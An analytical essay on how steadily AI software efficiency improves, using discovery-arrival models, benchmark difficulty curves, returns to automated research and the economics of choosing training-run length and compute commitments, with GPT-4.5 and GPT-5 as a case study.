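A new model usually combines many improvements, so successes and failures partly cancel out. Suppose each project has a 50 percent chance of adding one point to the index and otherwise adds nothing. One project adds half a point on average, with a standard deviation of half a point. Sixteen independent projects add 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation falls from 100 percent of the average gain to 25 percent. This averaging fails when many improvements depend on one discovery, as they did with reasoning.

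Competition also makes the record rise in smaller steps, because other companies release models between one company's releases. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records from o1-mini to Fable 5. Without Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record would have risen 4.8 points in one step, from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro, instead of in steps of 2.8 and 2.0. The scores of a company that rarely releases models can rise far more unevenly. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, and its next model in the table, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 a year later, a gain of 19.5 points. Muse Spark was still 6 points below the record.

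Companies also split large gains into stages. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, then the full o1 three months later, so the largest jump in the table appears as two steps of about 6 points. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and raised its score by 4 points without changing the version number. Companies choose when to release models, so the dates in the table can be months later than the discoveries behind the gains.

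Because the index also rises with compute, strong compute growth could hide slow software progress in a given year. This probably did not happen in the year to February 2026, when the record rose 13.6 points, close to the usual rate, even though Epoch AI saw little growth in training compute. Using more compute for each answer may have contributed to the rise.

Whether progress looks steady also depends on the unit. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, a steady gain of 14 points a year means that models can handle tasks seven times as long each year. The jump of late 2024 would be nearly a sixfold increase in half a year.

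### Why single benchmarks jump more

A benchmark score changes slowly when a model is far too weak for the test, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100 percent. Epoch AI describes this with the curve

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. The middle two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the outer rows follow from the formula:

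| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 95% |

Capability rises by 10 points from each row to the next, but the ARC-AGI score rises by 21 points, then 47, then 23. At 14 ECI points a year, models would take 11 months to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. The same growth in capability would therefore look like a breakthrough to somebody who followed only ARC-AGI, but gradual to somebody who followed only WeirdML.

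A score near the top of a test also gives little information about a model's capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that fits a deliberately simple model to Epoch AI's data, estimates that a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95 percent implies 176, give or take 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Its overall ECI is only 166, so judging it by this one test would overstate its progress by 10 points or more, equivalent to at least eight months of progress at the current rate. Part of the difference is real specialisation. Epoch AI gave it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, compared with 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

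A new model can improve sharply on one test and by an ordinary amount on another. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. On the programming test FrontierSWE v2, its score rose only from 56.3 to 69.9 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Companies choose which results to announce, so readers hear more about the large gains.

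### Gains with secret methods

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 shows how little an outsider can conclude from a strong result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol, beat GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, OpenAI's own test, at about a seventh of the cost. On an outside test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

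These are running costs, so they are not direct evidence about training. The standard price per token had fallen by only 20 percent. If the cost per task is tokens times price, the new model must have used at most 42 percent as many tokens. On another OpenAI test, GDPval v2, it used only 22 percent fewer. The saving could come from better reasoning training, distillation or a different setting for reasoning length, and the published figures don't distinguish between them.

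OpenAI attributed GPT-6 Astra's gains to years of research and big bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. This explanation leaves out how much each area contributed and how much extra compute went into the model.

Suppose a company's new model is as good as its old recipe would have been with six times the compute. If the company used the same amount of compute as before, the software gain is 6x. If it used three times as much, the gain is 2x, and if it used six times as much, there was no software gain. Outsiders see the same scores at release in all three cases. They also never see the disappointing runs that the company did not release, so they cannot tell from launches how often a promising method fails.

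## Few large discoveries or many small ones?

How steadily software improves depends on the size of the discoveries behind it. Dozens of small improvements a year would add up to a fairly steady rate of progress, but one major discovery every few years would not.

Dario Amodei, an industry insider, described these sizes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, frequently of about 1.2x, sometimes of about 2x and once in a while of about 10x. He guessed that they total about 4x a year, but he did not say how often each size occurs or which discoveries gave 10x. His multipliers also include faster code, which counts as compute growth.

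Amodei treats a change in what companies scale up as a separate kind of progress. His example is reinforcement learning for reasoning. Companies were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million produced huge gains, and they were quickly moving towards spending hundreds of millions. A single discovery can therefore produce a long series of gains as companies spend more on it.

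### A model with random arrivals

Suppose that discoveries of Amodei's three sizes arrive independently, at average rates of 3 small, 0.6 medium and 0.2 large ones a year, or about one large discovery every five years. These rates are invented, but they roughly reproduce Amodei's total of 4x a year.

Logarithms turn the multiplication of gains into addition. The average gain in a year is

3 ln 1.2 + 0.6 ln 2 + 0.2 ln 10 = 1.423

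and e^1.423 is about 4.2, so the average is 4.2x a year. For independent arrivals, the variance uses the squares of the same logarithms:

3 (ln 1.2)² + 0.6 (ln 2)² + 0.2 (ln 10)² = 1.448

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 1.203, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3.

| Size of gain | Arrivals per year | Share of the average gain | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 3 | 38% | 7% |
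| 2x | 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 10x | 0.2 | 32% | 73% |

The 10x discoveries account for about a third of the progress but nearly three quarters of the variance. Few years are close to the average. In 82 percent of years there is no 10x discovery, and the average gain is 2.6x. In years with exactly one, the average gain is 26x. Even over five years, there is a 37 percent chance of no 10x discovery and a 26 percent chance of two or more.

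With the same average of 4.2x a year, progress would be much steadier if it consisted only of 1.2x gains. About eight would arrive each year, and one standard deviation would be a factor of 1.7. If it consisted only of 10x gains, one would arrive every 19 months on average, and one standard deviation would be a factor of 6.1.

Even a long record of progress leaves the yearly rate uncertain. With perfect data on ten years of progress in the mixed model, the measured yearly rate would still have a one-standard-deviation range of 2.8x to 6.1x. A single AI model near the trend is even weaker evidence of steady progress. Amodei argued that DeepSeek-V3 was an expected point on the existing cost curve. He assumed that costs fell about 4x a year and that V3 was about 2x behind US models developed a year earlier, so an eightfold lower training cost would have been on trend. But in the arrival model,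 any one-year gain from 1.2x to 14x is within one standard deviation of the average.

The model multiplies gains together, but in practice they usually combine to less than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the step from LSTMs to modern Transformers, the total gain was about two thirds of the product of the individual gains on a logarithmic scale. If every gain in the model shrank to two thirds of its size on that scale, the average would fall to 2.6x a year and one standard deviation to a factor of 2.2. Discoveries may also come in clusters, as they did after the first reasoning models, which would make progress more uneven than the model implies.

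### Records from other fields of computing

Other fields have much longer records of improvements in algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, and progress mostly looked incremental over periods of several years. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength over four decades, roughly half from hardware.

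Over shorter periods, progress was less regular. Nearly all the improvement in chess programs since 2006 seemed to have come in one jump. One rating list that tested programs on equivalent hardware rose sharply in 2006 and 2008, when new versions of a program called Rybka appeared, but barely rose the twelve other times the leading program changed. CPLEX, a program for planning and scheduling problems, roughly doubled in speed each year on average, but some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others.

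The most detailed figures are for SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in successive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The time needed fell by 13 percent a year in the first two years and 36 percent a year in the next two. The organisers changed the computers in 2011, but Grace thought this probably could not explain the whole difference. For individual problems, the reductions over two years were spread almost evenly between zero and nearly 100 percent, though a few problems took two to ten times longer.

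Some individual problems had much larger jumps in speed. One took 311 seconds with a solver from 1994, 0.02 seconds with one from 1996 and 0.03 seconds with one from 2008. The researcher who compared these solvers had picked problems that illustrated fast progress. Grace warns about this kind of selection in general and puts more trust in competitions, where organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

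Even a famous jump can consist of many small steps. In October 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15 percent, compared with about 25 percent for everyone else. Their network, AlexNet, later became the baseline for Hernandez and Brown's measurements. In an email that Grace quotes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun attributed the win to an existing type of network, a very efficient program for graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks.

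*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to study 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. Hardware speed had increased smoothly, but algorithms had "large, but infrequent improvements."

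One example is the problem of finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first solution, from 1977, needed about n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Within two years, two better algorithms cut the operations needed for a list of a million numbers by a factor of a million and then by a further factor of about 50,000. Another in 1982 cut them by a further factor of about 20, and nobody has found a faster type of solution since. Averaged from 1977 to 2021, this is an improvement of 1.9x a year, but it all happened in the first five years.

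An individual problem can go decades without an improvement of this kind. An algorithm that needed n³ operations had a 1.55 percent chance per year of being replaced by one that needed n², which corresponds to an average wait of about 65 years. Among 100 such problems, one or two would improve in a typical year. A field can therefore advance quite regularly even when each problem improves only in rare jumps.

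The two studies differ partly because they count different things. Sherry and Thompson count an improvement only if it slows the growth in operations as the problem gets larger. They would not count a change that makes a program 1.2 times faster at every size, so their data leaves out small gains that would make progress look smoother. Grace's records cover the performance of finished programs, which includes gains from this kind of tuning. Training a language model is closer to Grace's examples because it benefits from tuning. It also has no exact solution, so it relies on approximate methods, which Sherry and Thompson excluded.

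Their results also show how much the value of a discovery can depend on scale. For finding the nearest match in a dataset, the total improvement was 15 times with 100 items but about 4 million times with 100 million. Across all families, the median improvement was 6 percent a year for a thousand items and 28 percent for a billion.

### Old discoveries and growing compute

If discoveries become more valuable with scale, software progress can look steady even when researchers find nothing new. The steadiness then comes from growing compute, because old discoveries keep gaining value as training runs get larger.

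Suppose a new method's scaling-law exponent is 1.2 times the old one's, so that its multiplier grows as C^0.2, where C is the new method's training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the multiplier grows by a factor of 5^0.2, or 1.38, each year. If compute only doubles each year, the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.15. On this view, measured software progress is regular because companies buy chips regularly, and it would slow if they stopped.

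The best evidence that a few large discoveries account for most progress comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the measured gain from 2012 to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Steven Byrnes estimates that later improvements to the core learning method add about 30 percent a year. That rate would allow few large discoveries, since it amounts to about three gains of 1.2x every two years, or one doubling every two and a half years. Amodei's figure of 4x a year would compound to about 16,000x over seven years, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from definitions, since Byrnes's 30 percent excludes better data and post-training.

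Byrnes connects the question to an older dispute about machine learning. One camp expects researchers to get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they take up a task, unless someone finds a fundamentally different approach. The other expects thousands of person-years of work to uncover a great many improvements that together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first camp, though he does not consider such comparisons strong evidence.

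Old discoveries and growing compute alone do not explain recent progress. Capabilities kept improving in the year to February 2026 although training compute grew little, and reasoning training was a new discovery that scaling the old methods would not have produced. The argument therefore explains much of the regularity before 2023 better than it explains progress since.

Growing compute could also make software progress more regular by helping researchers find new ideas. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on existing computers. As hardware improves, researchers can explore more of these ideas, and some turn out to work. This would help explain why algorithms and hardware improved at similar rates in Grace's study. It would also mean hiring more researchers, or replacing them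 with AI systems, has a limited effect unless they also get more computing power.

### Returns to automated research

If AI systems take over research, each improvement in efficiency could let the same chips do more research. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, which economists describe with a number r. When the total research effort so far doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r.

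Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the amount of research they do per month is proportional to software efficiency. To double efficiency, they have to multiply the total effort so far by 2^(1/r). But after each doubling, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The doublings speed up if r is greater than 1, come at a constant pace if r is 1, and slow down if r is less than 1.

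According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it. An invented example shows how easily an estimate can move from one side to the other. If total research effort doubled each year while efficiency rose 3x, r would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If efficiency rose 10x a year instead, as Ho guesses, r would be about 3.3. However, part of the past progress came from growing training compute. Forethought suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve the two estimates to about 0.8 and 1.7. At 0.8, each doubling of efficiency would take about 20 percent longer than the one before, and at 1.7 it would take about a quarter less time.

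Forethought expects data limits to lengthen every step by a similar proportion, so they would delay progress without changing whether it accelerates. It considers the need for larger training runs a more serious obstacle that could plausibly prevent a runaway acceleration.

Experiments need compute too, especially the larger ones that test whether a method works at the frontier. Ho points out that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 medium-sized tests a year, and 10 percent of them succeed. If automated researchers produce ten times as many ideas, the company still gets only 10 improvements, because it cannot test the rest. If they also choose better experiments, so that 20 percent succeed, it gets 20. Automated research would therefore help more by improving the choice of experiments than by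 producing more ideas.

Ho can imagine ways around this, such as many methods that work equally well at every size, or a few that greatly improve results without more training compute. He suspects these are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found them already, but he allows that far more capable AI researchers might succeed. Reviewing the evidence made him think a runaway acceleration is less likely, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. In the arrival model, an average year would bring that much progress if discoveries of all sizes came eight times as often.

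AI researchers may also be better at small improvements than at large ones. Forethought points out that today's models learn techniques such as the Transformer from millions of articles, questions and programs that people have written. When an AI system invents something fundamentally new, no such material exists, so AI researchers may understand it poorly. They could write their own examples, but this would take time and compute, so companies might avoid some promising new approaches. Large discoveries could therefore arrive less often, or take longer to produce further gains.

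Working in parallel also has limits. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that the difficulty of dividing up the work, coordinating it and combining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Adding more AI researchers would then produce smaller and smaller increases in the rate of discovery.

### Evidence so far

Measurements of AI's contribution mostly concern programming. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported on work on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors added a piece of code that would normally take a great deal of effort on about 8 percent of working days, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI considers this a sign that AI is helping. But the figure measures work on a product, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries about training.

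Experiments that vary researchers' resources would provide better evidence. Ho suggests studying what happens to software progress when researchers have too little compute. If progress slowed sharply, automation alone would probably do little to speed it up, but if it barely slowed, the supply of good researchers would be the more likely limit.

The arrival model gives an idea of what different outcomes would mean for a forecaster. The table keeps the same three sizes of discovery and changes only how often they arrive. The last column divides the standard deviation by the average gain, both on a logarithmic scale, so a lower percentage means steadier progress.

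| Effect of automation | Average gain per year | One standard deviation | Relative unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.2x | 3.3x | 85% |
| All discoveries four times as frequent | 297x | 11x | 42% |
| Only 1.2x gains four times as frequent | 21x | 3.8x | 43% |
| No more 10x gains, others unchanged | 2.6x | 1.9x | 65% |

Faster research would make progress steadier relative to its average, but it would also make the forecast for a given year less precise in absolute terms, because more discoveries would fall within that year. If discoveries of every size became four times as frequent, one standard deviation would grow from a factor of 3.3 to 11.

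The need for large experiments and the difficulty of learning new techniques suggest that automation would speed up small gains more than large ones, as in the third row. The average gain would then be five times higher than without automation, and the timing of the rare 10x discoveries would still account for about 60 percent of the variance.

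## What the uncertainty does to a training plan

A developer has to commit to a data centre and order chips before it knows what training methods it will have when the chips arrive. It can plan around the growth of compute, but it also has to guess how much its methods will improve, and that guess can change the size of the training run it needs by a factor of a hundred.

### What a developer has to decide early

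Developers usually commit to buildings and power a year or two before a training run and order chips about half a year before it. When the run starts, they fix the number of parameters, the tokeniser and most of the architecture, because changing them later usually means starting again. By then they have also collected most of the text. They have only some freedom to change the length of the run, because they plan the gradual lowering of the learning rate around an expected end date. They can decide much later which data to use in the last part of training, how to do post-training, and whether to release the model.

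OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows how long this takes. OpenAI began its derisking runs about a year before the main run, which Epoch AI thinks probably lasted from May to September 2024. The company released the model in February 2025, about 21 months after the first of those runs. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, the model's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, so most of its training text was at least 16 months old at release.

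Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost would be about $400 million at the middle of these ranges, $130 million at the low end of all three, and $1.2 billion at the high end, though neither extreme is likely.

The choice of model also depends on the hardware. A mixture-of-experts model sends tokens between chips that hold different experts, so it needs a different network between chips than a dense model does. ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5*, a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's account, reports that the limits of the computing system directly influenced GPT-4.5's architecture. A method that arrives after the developer has built the network may therefore work less well on it.

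### A projection for 18 months

Suppose a developer is planning a training run for 18 months from now. If training compute grows 4x to 5x a year, it will grow about 8x to 11x by then. Anson Ho's 80 percent interval for software progress, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 2x to 50x a year. If progress stays within that interval, it will contribute a further factor of about 2.8 to 350 over the same 18 months.

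| | Growth per year | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x to 5x | 8x to 11x |
| Software | 2x to 50x | 2.8x to 354x |
| Effective compute | 8x to 250x | 23x to about 4,000x |

The compute row agrees with what Microsoft planned. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Microsoft's chief executive said the company had multiplied its training capacity for OpenAI's models by 10 every 18 months, or 4.6x a year.

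Uncertainty about software progress makes it hard to choose the size of the run. Suppose the developer wants 100 times today's effective compute in 18 months. If software improves 2x a year, the developer will need 35 times today's training compute, about three times what the compute trend would supply. At 10x a year, the run would need 3.2 times today's compute, and at 50x a year, less than a third of it.

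Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the average rate. Ho's interval reflects outsiders' uncertainty about past progress, which better records would reduce. The interval also reflects catch-up progress, so the top of the range is probably too high for a leading developer.

A developer with private data can predict its software gains much better than an outsider can. It knows how much compute its models used, including in post-training. It can train models with an old recipe at several sizes and measure how much better its current recipe is. It also knows which improvements it has found but not yet used, so it can plan on a well-tested 10x method that outsiders would have to treat as a matter of luck.

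Even perfect records would not reveal what researchers will discover next. The model of random discoveries in the last section gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty would remain. If Ho's interval is a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, uncertainty about the average rate contributes a factor of 6.6 over 18 months (one standard deviation). The timing of discoveries contributes a factor of 4.4, and the two combine to a factor of 11. Learning the exact average would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 11 to 4.4, which still leaves a 19x range between one standard deviation below the average and one above it. The arrival rates in that model are invented, so only the rough proportions matter. Separately, a method may work less well in the developer's large run than in small tests.

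### When to start a run

A developer with a deadline can start training now or wait for better methods. Scientists once faced the same choice when their computers were improving quickly. In 1999, when computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues) showed that any calculation that would take more than 26 months should start later, on a faster machine. The paper is half-joking, but its mathematics is sound.

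Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the idea to AI. In the simplest version for software, the developer has a fixed set of chips that perform R operations a year. It must finish by time T and uses the methods available at its starting time S for the whole run. If methods improve at a continuous rate g, the run's effective compute is proportional to

E = R · (T − S) · e^(gS)

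Starting later shortens the run but improves the method. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

g(T − S) − 1 = 0, so T − S = 1/g

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiplier. At 2x a year, g is 0.693 and the best run length is 1.44 years, or 17 months. It falls to 5 months at 10x and 3 months at 50x. At the best length, starting a day earlier gains as much from extra computing as it loses from using an older method.

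Choosing the wrong length wastes effective compute. This table shows how much of the best possible result the developer would get:

| Planned run length | True progress 2x a year | 10x a year | 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 100% | 33% | 5% |
| 5 months | 61% | 100% | 84% |
| 3 months | 40% | 89% | 100% |

A run that is too long does more harm than one that is too short by the same factor. A developer who doesn't know the rate would do well to plan for about 5 months, which gives at least 61 percent of the best result in all three cases. Sevilla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, that uncertain investors avoid committing money to long projects.

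Faster chips shorten the best run further, because the developer also gains from waiting for them. Epoch AI later updated the calculation with software progress of 3x a year and hardware that becomes 1.35x cheaper per operation each year. The limit was 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs had been getting longer, and Epoch AI expected them to reach this limit around 2027. But its interval for software progress was only 2x to 6x a year. With Ho's range of 2x to 50x, the limit could be from 3 to 12 months, and his best guess of 10x gives 4.6 months. If that guess is right, GPT-4.5's run of 3 to 5.4 months was already close to the limit.

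The rule assumes that methods stay fixed once training starts, which is too strict. Training programs regularly save checkpoints of the model's state so that they can resume after a crash. A reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* that developers can also resume from a checkpoint with a better learning method. They can change the data at that point too.

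Suppose improvements that a developer can adopt during a run arrive at rate a, and those it has to fix at the start arrive at rate f. Effective compute then becomes

E = R · e^(fS) · (e^(aT) − e^(aS)) / a

and the best run length is

T − S = ln(1 + a/f) / a

If total progress is 10x a year and half of it, on a logarithmic scale, can be applied to a run already under way, the best run length rises from 5.2 to 7.2 months. If three quarters can, it rises to 9.6 months, and if all of it can, there is no limit. These figures assume that a change made mid-run works as well as it would have from the start, so they are probably somewhat too high.

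Developers can also add chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added an analysis of this case, in which budgets rise steadily and the developer spends new money on the latest hardware but keeps the method fixed. With the original growth rates, the best run lasts 10.2 months, compared with 6.5 months if the developer can't add hardware.

Real developers do not seem to follow the rule. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 study by a student working with Epoch AI, checked the rule against 95 training runs and found that they used chips averaging two and a half years old. Longer runs did not use worse chips, though the rule implies they would. New chips appear only every year or two, so waiting a few months often brings no better hardware. Members of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, said that progress in hardware and software was too unpredictable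 to plan around. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which was within nearly all the limits Epoch AI had calculated. In a reply, an Epoch AI researcher defended a limit of about a year but agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the downside of a late release.

Waiting also costs money if the developer already has the chips. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values an idle H100 at no less than its rental price of $2.40 an hour. At that price, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for a month costs $173 million, and a 100-day run on them costs $576 million. If methods improve 10x a year, waiting a month makes the run 21 percent more effective, which is worth about $121 million of computing. That is less than the cost of the idle chips, so starting now is better. At 50x a year, the gain is worth $222 million, so waiting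 is better. A company that can rent out its chips or use them for experiments in the meantime loses less by waiting.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times more compute than the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so this conclusion rests on outside estimates.

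GPT-4.5 seems to have performed roughly as scaling laws predicted. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz before its release that the model showed scaling could continue. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow checked this independently by using eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's compute, scored on or above the estimated trend.

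The plan went wrong because a cheaper method appeared. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, the same month GPT-4.5's main run probably ended. Until then, according to Epoch AI, most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. With reasoning training, a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The new methods would cut the pre-training cost to $20 million, so the total would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

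This factor of ten varies with the benchmark, so GPT-4.5 may still have been better at some tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* launch page presented pre-training and reasoning as complementary, and larger models as a stronger base for reasoning. So in principle, the best model would have combined GPT-4.5's size with the new post-training.

Epoch AI gives several reasons why OpenAI did not build that model for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning makes a model attempt many tasks, and each attempt takes more time and compute with a larger model. Tuning the new methods on such a model would have needed more experiments than OpenAI had time or chips for. OpenAI also had too little suitable post-training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI saw it as a disaster that its huge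 model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Running costs probably mattered too. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and GPT-4o at $5. Epoch AI is unsure how much running costs mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled GPT-4.5 into a cheaper model.

Someone who extrapolated the compute of OpenAI's models would have expected GPT-5 to use far more than it did. Even someone who knew its compute in advance, but not its method, would have expected it to be worse than GPT-4.5. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas the largest runs, at 5x a year, would have grown 56-fold. The trend in the largest runs could therefore continue and still be a poor guide to the best models.

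Epoch AI did not expect this to last. By one estimate it cites, developers were multiplying post-training compute by 10 every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute matches it after eight months, and further growth then requires a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but did not state the training compute when it explained the model's gains, so the prediction is still untested.

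There is much less public evidence about other runs. Epoch AI mentions Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best competing models on benchmarks. That result is consistent with Meta's methods helping less than it had hoped, but outsiders don't know what Meta expected. Companies rarely explain why they shrink or delay a run, and GPT-4.5 may be unusual mainly because OpenAI released and discussed it.

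### Spending most of the compute on experiments

The most direct way to reduce the risk is to test methods before the main run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it, or 10 percent, went to the final training runs of models it released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similar proportions at two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. Final runs took 12.3 percent of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, though the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model. All three shares are of spending, not operations. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

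The rest of the money is partly insurance against bad methods, but it also pays for synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. OpenAI's figures are also approximate, because they come from reports about investor documents that included projections for the end of 2024.

In an invented example, a developer must decide whether to test a new method that is equally likely to double or halve effective compute in the main run. If the developer adopts it without testing, effective compute averages 1.25 times what the old method would give. With a perfect test, the developer uses the method only when it works, and the average rises to 1.5. If the test takes 10 percent of the compute, the average falls to 1.35, which is still better than not testing.

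Small tests can be wrong, however. If a test is right only 80 percent of the time, the average is 1.35 before subtracting the compute it uses and 1.22 after, so the developer would do better to skip the test and take the risk. At that accuracy, a test is worth running only if it uses less than about 7 percent of the compute. A developer therefore gains little from using more compute for experiments unless they are large or careful enough to predict the results of the main run.

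Experiments also help competitors, who can skip many failed attempts once a leading company has shown what works. Lagging companies would therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

### Committing in stages

A developer can also divide a large decision into smaller ones, keeping the right to invest later without any obligation to do so. Economists call this right a real option. It becomes more valuable as the future becomes less certain, because the holder can invest if conditions turn out well and decline if they don't. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that adopt AI. The paper is purely theoretical, and its author works for a firm that invests in AI.

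For a training run, a developer could start with small tests, then do a few large derisking runs and then the main run, with checks along the way. If it abandons a $400 million run after using a fifth of the compute, it loses only $80 million and can use the chips for something else.

This works only if the early signs are reliable. Lockwood quotes a member of the GPT-4.5 team who said that, about half the time, something that looked really bad turned out to be fine. A company that stopped every run that looked bad would abandon many good ones. The estimated finish date was also a poor guide at first. Early in the run it was up to two years away, and it moved much closer after engineers fixed several problems. Most of that change came from getting more operations out of the same machines, so judging the training method by the estimated date would have been a mistake.

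Staging is harder for buildings. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns about data centres financed over many years on the assumption that their chips will stay in heavy use. If the technology changes, a data centre may lose its value before its owner has repaid the debt. The paper compares this with the fibre-optic cables that telephone companies laid around 2000. The cables were useful in the end, but many companies had laid them too early and with the wrong kind of finance.

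Caution can mean giving up computing capacity. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft gave up a number of sites it had planned to lease. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told Patel that he had not wanted to be stuck with a huge amount of one chip generation and four or five years of depreciation. He also wanted capacity in more countries and less dependence on a single customer, so uncertainty about training methods was at most part of the reason.

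Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and took part in the interview, had forecast that Microsoft would have 12 to 13 GW of data-centre capacity by 2028. After the pause, he expected about 9.5 GW. Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took over sites Microsoft had given up. He expected Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size in this business, to overtake it by the end of 2027. If demand for compute stays high, Microsoft will have given up a lot of business for flexibility.

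### Smaller runs and flexible clusters

A developer can do several shorter training runs instead of one long one and start each with the latest methods. Suppose a cluster is available for a year. A single 12-month run gets 12 months of computing with the methods available on the first day. With four three-month runs, the last starts after nine months. If methods improve 10x a year, they are by then 5.6 times better, so the last run has the effective compute of 17 months with the old methods. If they improve only 2x a year, they are 1.7 times better, and the last run is equivalent to 5 months.

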